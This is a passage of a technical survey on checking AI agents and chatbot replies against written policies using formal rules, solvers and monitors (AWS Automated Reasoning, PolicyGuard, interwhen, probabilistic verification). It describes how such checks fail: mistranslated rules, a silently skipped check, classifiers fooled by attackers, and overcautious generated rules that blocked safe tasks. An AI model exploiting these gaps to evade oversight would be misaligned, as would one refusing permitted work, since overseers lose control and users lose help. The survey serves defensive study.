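The drawback of strictness was clearer on AgentDojo. When not under attack, agents completed 62.5% of tasks under FORGE's policy but only 33.2% under a stricter policy on information flow. The two policies let through about the same proportion of attacks, so the stricter one brought no measurable gain in security. However, the policies differed in their rules as well as in how they handled gaps.

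LeanGuard requires a permission for every call, and the policy used on DTap had none for changing data. Its heavy loss of legitimate tasks there is therefore closer to a measure of the effect of default deny with too few permissions.

For text, the best indication is An and colleagues' test of Amazon's service with uncorrected rules. In that test, blocking every reply without a VALID result would have stopped 85% of the correct answers and let very few wrong ones through. A policy corrected by a human would probably do better.

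AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* suggests a different response to each kind of gap, rather than blocking every reply that isn't VALID. If a reply is SATISFIABLE, the chatbot should rewrite it or ask the user a question. The guide recommends a limit of two to five rewrites, after which the company can send the best version with a warning. If the reply is too complex to check, the company can shorten it or tell the user that it could not be verified. If the reply is unrelated to the policy, the company can send it unchecked or leave it to other filters, which is default allow unless one of those filters blocks it.

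A configuration mistake can have the same effect. With two of Amazon's interfaces, the service skips the check if the developer hasn't marked the text that needs checking. The request still succeeds, and the only sign of the skipped check is a usage count of zero. AWS therefore tells developers to confirm that the count is above zero.

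## Errors in turning policy text into rules and model output into facts

A checker can apply R1 correctly and still give the wrong verdict. Before the checker runs, somebody has to turn "Never state a dose" into a rule that software can apply. Then, for every reply, a person or a program has to decide whether d is true. A solver that treats rules as statements and a program that stores them as pairs both depend on these steps. Neither can usually detect an error in them, because a formula for the wrong rule looks just like a formula for the right one.

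AWS's advice to check the translation when a result looks wrong covers only the second of these, because it is meant for customers who are certain of their rules.

### The manager's secretary

*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports an early test of translating policy text into rules. Wiles asked the January 2024 version of GPT-4 to turn four English rules into code based on reified input/output logic. Three of the four programs ran and looked correct but encoded the wrong rule. Wiles accepted all three and found the errors only while preparing the paper.

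One of the rules was about secretaries. Whatever a manager is obliged to do, his secretary must write in his agenda. After three rounds of correction, GPT-4 produced a program that works like this:

```
listed actions: attend a meeting, review reports, conduct an evaluation

rule(manager, action, secretary):
    if the action is listed, the secretary must write it down
    otherwise, the secretary has no obligation
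```

GPT-4 also wrote three tests and noted the result it expected from each:

| Manager, action, secretary | Expected result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| John, attend a meeting, Alice | Alice must write it down. | Alice must write it down. |
| Mike, sign documents, Sarah | no obligation | no obligation |
| Dave, review reports, Laura | no obligation, because Dave isn't a manager | **Laura must write it down.** |

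The program takes the manager's name as an input but never uses it, so anyone's plan to review reports creates a duty for Laura. GPT-4 wrote a function called `isManager` that the program never calls. Calling it wouldn't have helped, because it labels any name it receives "manager", and the program has no record of who the managers are. A comment beside the test gave the correct result, but neither GPT-4 nor Wiles caught that the output contradicted it.

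The second silent error affected the rule that people who are blond or not wearing a tie must leave the room. GPT-4's program ordered everyone out, including Alice, who was wearing a tie and wasn't blond. Three of the four tests involved people who did have to leave, so the results looked mostly right. The third error affected a rule that a satellite must stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. The program measured distance along the Earth's surface, so a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station would count as zero kilometres away.

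The remaining rule, that every man must run, gave the right output. But the program treated anyone it was given as a man, when a separate constitutive rule should have determined whether they were.

This was a small test, with one model, one session and one judge, and current models translate much better. It still illustrates that errors are more dangerous when the code runs despite them. GPT-4 also invented a nonexistent function, but that error was easy to catch because the code wouldn't run.

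### Good translations of incomplete policies

*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to read a policy and write a small checking program for each rule. For a shop's rule that refunds must go back to the original payment method, the program compares the account that paid with the account receiving the refund and reports a violation if they differ. The checks run while an agent works, and the agent gets an explanation when it breaks a rule.

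Bhat and colleagues tested this on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, with a fairly small open model as the agent:

| Checks | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 32.2% |
| Written from the policy alone | 42.1% |
| Also rules added after studying the agent's mistakes | 71.1% |
| Also a check that the agent takes the actions the user's request calls for | 87.7% |

The largest gain came from rules that the policy didn't contain. For example, the policy allowed a data top-up of at most 2 GB, but the task required exactly 2 GB. A perfect translation of "at most" would allow a 1 GB top-up, and so would a model judge reading the policy in English. Some of the gain may come from fitting the rules to the benchmark, since the team found the rules by studying runs on it. Still, a company that studies its own assistant's mistakes would probably find missing rules too.

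Vague policies caused the opposite problem by making the generated checks too cautious. Another benchmark, AgentSafetyBench, lists calling tools before obtaining "the necessary information" as a failure to avoid, but the policy doesn't specify which information is necessary. With the generated checks, the safety score rose from 48.8% to 58.3%, but agents became less helpful on tasks they could have completed safely.

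Some clauses are too vague to encode. In *AUDAGENT*, Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025) built a tool that checks how an AI agent handles personal data against its provider's privacy policy. They concluded that they couldn't write a usable rule for the retention periods that OpenAI's policy sets by weighing factors such as potential risk. They also reduced every purpose for processing data to "relevant" or "irrelevant" to the agent's task. These decisions keep the model simple, but the tool can't report a breach of a clause that the translation left out.

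### Do independent translators agree?

One way to catch mistakes is to have several models translate the same policy and compare the results. Zheng and colleagues had Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each list the categories of data covered by four privacy policies. They kept a category only if at least three models had found it. Adding up their results for each policy gives these rates of agreement:

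| Privacy policy | Categories each model listed | Listed categories that passed the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 to 12 | 37 of 39 (95%) |
| OpenAI | 10 to 13 | 40 of 46 (87%) |
| Google's Gemini | 12 to 20 | 47 of 62 (76%) |
| DeepSeek | 6 to 12 | 38 of 40 (95%) |

Agreement was lowest for Gemini's policy, which doesn't follow the usual structure. The table covers only the categories, and listing categories is easier than working out the conditions attached to them.

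Zheng and colleagues also calculate how much a vote should increase confidence. If each of M models is right with probability α, and m of them include an item, the probability that the item belongs in the policy is

1 / (1 + ((1 − α)/α)^(2m − M)).

If four models are each right 80% of the time and three of them vote for an answer, the probability that it is correct is about 94%. The formula assumes that the models make their mistakes independently, which the team admits is an idealisation. Models trained on similar text may well misread a clause in the same way.

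Majority voting can also discard a correct answer that only one model gives. Only DeepSeek identified "Temporary Chat Data", a category that OpenAI's policy mentions in its section on retention, so the vote removed it. The team then scored the models against the vote as if it were the truth, so DeepSeek's correct answer counted against it.

Comparable figures for people would help separate ambiguity in the text from the models' mistakes. If several lawyers encoded the same statute separately and disagreed as often as these models, the text would probably be the cause. None of these projects ran such a test. The DAPRECO team's planned questionnaires would have measured only agreement with an existing encoding.

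Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, a team mostly from AWS, looked at how far a majority can be trusted. They had Claude Sonnet 3.7 translate each text into logic ten times and used a solver to group the translations that were logically equivalent. They measured how scattered the translations were by their entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of group i. The entropy is zero if all ten translations agree. With invented groups, and each group's share of the ten as its probability, the method works like this:

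| Sizes of the groups | Entropy | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 1 | 0.33 (low) | takes a translation from the largest group |
| 6, 4 | 0.67 (medium) | has a model choose between the two largest groups |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 1.37 (high) | merges the top two translations or discards the example |

The largest group becomes less reliable as the translations spread across more groups, but if any translation is correct, it is usually in one of the two largest groups.

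Hou and colleagues used the chosen translations to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. On FOLIO, a set of reasoning problems in English, its first translation was logically equivalent to the reference answer 44.1% of the time, up from 15.6% before training. At least one of ten attempts was correct on 55.2% of the problems. On the rest, voting could not have picked a correct translation, because none of the ten was correct. A larger current model should do much better, but voting could still only pick from the translations it produced.

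### Is "most adults take two tablets" a dose?

Suppose the company has written R1 to R3 correctly, and a user asks about ibuprofen. The assistant writes, "Most adults take two tablets." The sentence contains an amount, but it doesn't give the strength of the tablets or tell the user to take them. Whether d is true depends on what the company means by "states a dose":

| Meaning of d | Value of d | Reply without the warning | Reply with the warning |
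|---|---|---|---|
| The reply tells the user how much to take. | false | keeps R1 to R3 | breaks R3 |
| The reply mentions how much people take. | true | breaks R1 and R2 | breaks R1 |

The second meaning seems closer to the purpose of R1, since many readers would take two tablets. But both readings are reasonable. Until the company picks one, there is no correct value for a program to find, even by asking more models.

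In Amazon's service, the company would make this choice in a variable's description. AWS calls these descriptions the single most important factor in translation accuracy, and recommends including the different phrases users might use. The company could write, "Set to true if the reply mentions an amount that people usually take, even if it doesn't tell the user to take it." A language model applies that sentence to the reply without turning it into a formula, so it does much the same job as a model judge but answers a narrower question.

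Malik, Singh and Azad (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, turn each condition into an explicit question. Their system checks non-disclosure agreements, which are contracts to keep information secret, against a company's guidelines. One guideline objects to contracts that treat spoken information as confidential without requiring anyone to confirm it in writing. That part of the rule becomes

(the definition covers spoken information) ∧ ¬(the contract requires written confirmation).

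A language model reads the relevant clauses and answers a true-or-false question about each part, and it must give the text that supports each answer. The second question is whether spoken information must be put into writing or summarised in a written notice. It includes both options so that the answer doesn't depend on one particular phrase. A solver then combines the answers, so the model doesn't have to determine whether the contract complies.

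For the health assistant, the questions could be "Does the reply mention an amount of medicine that people take, even in general terms?" and "Does the reply tell the user to ask a pharmacist?" R1 to R3 would all use the same two answers, so the verdicts couldn't contradict one another.

Questions about whether a contract lacks a requirement need extra care. If the system fails to retrieve the clause that requires written confirmation, the model will correctly classify that requirement as absent from the text it received. Applying the rule to this output will then flag a problem that the contract doesn't have.

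### When the translating models disagree

Amazon's service compares its models' translations of each exchange. The confidence score is the share of models whose translations are logically equivalent, and the customer sets the minimum share. Suppose five models translate the reply about two tablets. Three set `statesDose` to true and two set it to false:

| Threshold | Reading with 60% support | Reading with 40% support |
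|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | gets a definite result, such as INVALID | leads to a TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS finding |
| 0.9 | leads to a TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS finding | leads to a TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS finding |

The service reports the worst finding as the overall result and ranks ambiguity as the worst, so the overall result is ambiguous at either threshold. But at 0.5, a developer who acts on individual findings could treat the majority's reading as settled. The ambiguous finding includes up to two competing readings, along with scenarios in which they lead to different results. A policy author could use these to improve the variable's description. AWS recommends doing that before lowering the threshold, because a lower threshold also lets more wrong translations through.

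Models can all agree on a translation that omits a fact because the policy has no variable for it. The student's fake doctor's note can pass this way if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. AWS advises customers to treat untranslated parts as a warning, so a company that sends approved replies automatically should hold back any reply that contains them.

### What "up to 99%" counts

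Amazon advertises "up to 99%" accuracy for these checks, but AWS's guide to how they work doesn't define the figure. An and colleagues' test with uncorrected rules suggests one thing it could mean. This table lays out the full results:

| | Approved as VALID | Not approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | 169 | 962 | 1,131 |
| Other answers | 10 | 548 | 558 |
| Total | 179 | 1,510 | 1,689 |

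The service avoided a wrong approval in 1,679 of 1,689 decisions, or 99.4%. A program that never approved anything would score 100% on that measure, because the measure leaves out valid answers that weren't approved. The service failed to approve 962 of these. If they also counted as errors, its accuracy would be about 42%.

By these figures, 10 of the 179 approvals were wrong, or 5.6%. This rate matters to a customer who sends approved answers to users without further checks. It is low for rules that no human had corrected, but much higher than a reader would expect from "up to 99%".

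### Where the facts come from

How often a program gets the facts wrong depends heavily on where it looks for them. Bhat and colleagues compared the facts that their system extracted with the true values:

| Source of the facts | Facts checked | Wrong | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, read directly by ordinary code | 14,587 | 0 | 0 |
| Users' messages, read by a small language model | 398 | 0 | 0 |
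| A model's reasoning about a maze, read by the same model | about 12,000 | 5 | 15 |

The perfect score on tool calls is unsurprising because each value has a labelled field. The values in users' messages were simple, such as phone numbers and countries. Replacing the small model with GPT-5.4 changed the final scores by at most 0.4 percentage points.

Personal data in ordinary text are harder to find. Zheng and colleagues used Presidio, a Microsoft tool that combines fixed patterns with trained models to detect data such as names and email addresses. It found 75% of the personal data in one set of prompts and 52% in another. The rest never reached the formal check, so the check might have passed a transfer that the policy forbids.

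For complete verdicts, Malik and colleagues provide a direct comparison with model judges. They used 95 guidelines and five real contracts, which gave 475 decisions, and the company's legal team verified the answers. GPT-4.1 either judged each contract directly or answered PolicyGuard's narrower questions. The table gives averages over the five contracts:

| Method | Correct decisions | Reported violations that were real | Real violations found | Correct in all ten repeated runs |
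|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "compliant" | 86.5% | none reported | 0% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 75.8% | 31% | 68% | 69.1% |
| PolicyGuard with GPT-4.1 | 93.4% | 68% | 81% | 92.1% |

The judge made more than three times as many mistakes as PolicyGuard, mostly by reporting violations that weren't there. Asking the judge to reason step by step didn't help much. PolicyGuard was also more stable, with 97% of its decisions the same in all ten runs.

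Much of PolicyGuard's advantage over the model judge came from rewriting the guidelines, not from the logic. PolicyGuard replaces each guideline with a more explicit rule before it writes any formula. When Malik and colleagues gave the judge these rules along with the original text, its accuracy rose from 76.1% to 84.4%, nearly halfway to PolicyGuard's 93.4%. A company that prefers a model judge could rewrite its policy in the same way.

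The gap also narrows when a stronger model judges the contracts. On a subset of 40 guidelines and four contracts, Claude Opus 4.6 worked from the original guidelines and got 85.0% of decisions right. PolicyGuard with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 87.1%, a difference of three or four decisions out of 160. All of these models are now old, and every decision concerned one company's guidelines, so the comparison doesn't settle which method would do better today. The paper is also inconsistent about how common violations were. It reports that roughly 70% of cases were compliant but that always answering "compliant" was right 86.5% of the time, and these two figures should match.

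These results suggest that most failures in working systems arise in translation, whichever logic a company chooses. With tool calls, the facts are reliable and most failures come from missing or vague rules, while with free text the facts are often wrong too. None of the teams sorted all its failures by cause, so this conclusion rests on judgement. Better translation also can't repair a policy that conflicts with itself, because even if translated perfectly, R1 and R4 together still forbid and require the dose in an emergency.

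### Carrying uncertainty through to the verdict

Programs that extract facts often produce a probability, which a formal checker must round to true or false. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, argue that rounding too early loses information. In their example, an agent tries to send text to an outside service, and a rule forbids this if the text depends on any message containing confidential company information. A classifier assigns a probability of 0.45 that one earlier message contains such information and 0.25 that another does. With a cut-off of 0.5, both are rounded to "false" and the monitor allows the transfer.

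The chance that at least one message is confidential may be well above 0.5. If the two facts are independent, it is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 0.59. If the messages are never both confidential, it is 0.70. Solko-Breslin and colleagues keep the probabilities until the end, calculate the highest possible risk and compare it with the company's limit.

They avoid assuming independence because it can make a risky action look safe. In a longer example, an agent removes sensitive data from file A, combines the result with file B and sends it to a supplier. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and the removal tool fails with probability 0.1. The two calculations go like this:

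| Step | If the facts are independent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data from A remain | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | the smaller of 0.9 and 0.1 = 0.10 |
| Data from A or B are sensitive | 0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272 | 0.10 + 0.2 = 0.30 |

A company that blocks transfers with a risk of 30% or more would allow this one under the first calculation and block it under the second. The gap can grow when an agent repeats a step. A removal tool that misses a name the first time will probably miss it again, so the real risk may still be 10% after the agent runs the tool twice on a file. Multiplying the failure rates would give 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

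The same thing happens with the health assistant's rules. Suppose the reply about two tablets includes the pharmacist warning, and a classifier gives d a probability of 0.6. The reply breaks R1 if d is true and R3 if d is false, so the probabilities of violation are 0.6 for R1 and 0.4 for R3, and the reply is certain to break one of them. A program that treated the two violations as independent would put the chance of at least one at 76%. A checker that records how both probabilities depend on d can block the reply without determining whether it states a dose.

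The exact worst-case calculation has to cover every combination of facts, and each extra fact doubles the number of combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use a faster method that may overestimate the risk but never underestimates it. As a result, the monitor will sometimes block harmless actions.

The guarantee also depends on the input probabilities. An engineer can estimate a tool's failure rate by testing it on labelled examples and calculating an upper limit. For instance, if a tool made no errors on 398 values from users' messages, its error rate could still be as high as 0.75%, at 95% confidence. But the team assumes that attackers can't affect these rates, which is false if a user deliberately words a request to fool the classifier.

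Vague terms also make a classifier's probabilities hard to interpret. Whether a file contains a bank account number has a definite answer, so a probability of 0.6 expresses uncertainty about that answer. But if the company never decided whether "most adults take two tablets" states a dose, it is unclear what a probability of 0.6 refers to. It might predict how often human reviewers would say yes, which is useful, but the company still has to define the term before anyone can label examples and measure the classifier's errors.

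### Tests, back-translation and human review

Tests are the easiest way to find a wrong translation, provided they include cases on both sides of the rule. GPT-4's program for the rule about the blond and tieless passed three of its four tests because it ordered everyone out. Malik and colleagues' automatic tests have a similar weakness. For each rule, the team takes a compliant passage, has it rewritten to break the rule, and checks whether the system reports the violation. If it doesn't, a language model repairs the formula or the question. A rule that flagged every contract would pass this test. Adding the original compliant passage as a second test would catch this error, and might reduce the false alarms that still made up about a third of PolicyGuard's reports.

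Useful tests for the health assistant would include pairs of replies that differ only slightly, such as "Most adults take two tablets" and "Most adults take tablets with water". People who know the policy should write the expected answers before seeing the program's output. Somebody also has to compare those answers with the output, as the test with Dave the non-manager shows.

In back-translation, a person or model translates the finished rule back into English so that it can be compared with the original. The secretary program would become "If an action is on the list, the secretary must write it down," and a reader could immediately see that the manager was missing. The translator should work only from the code, without comments, because comments like GPT-4's describe what the code was supposed to do. PolicySummarizer does something similar for access policies.

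AWS also gives reviewers a fidelity report, which adds two scores to the links between rules and source sentences. One measures how much of the document the rules cover, and the other measures how closely they match it. A low coverage score could alert a reviewer to a clause the translation left out. But neither score can detect an error in the document itself, such as a failure to require exactly 2 GB.

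Formal proof can reduce the amount of code that people have to review. In one version of their system, Bhat and colleagues had a language model write a formal Lean specification of each rule, a program to check the rule, and a proof that the program matches the specification. People then need to review only the specification. On the telecom tasks, these programs scored 83.8%, close to the 87.7% for programs that people had validated by hand. But the proof can't protect against a wrong specification. If the specification left out the manager, a program that also left him out would still pass Lean's check.

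Human reviewers also have to work out which part to correct. Malik and colleagues describe a question about whether information had to be marked confidential "at the time of disclosure". The guideline didn't depend on the timing, so reviewers removed those words and left the formula alone. In another case, the model had answered every question correctly but the formula combined the answers too broadly, so the reviewers simplified it. In a third, the rule had worked as intended, but the lawyers decided that the clause needed no action in that contract. They recorded an exception and left the rule unchanged, because narrowing it might have hidden a real problem in a later contract.
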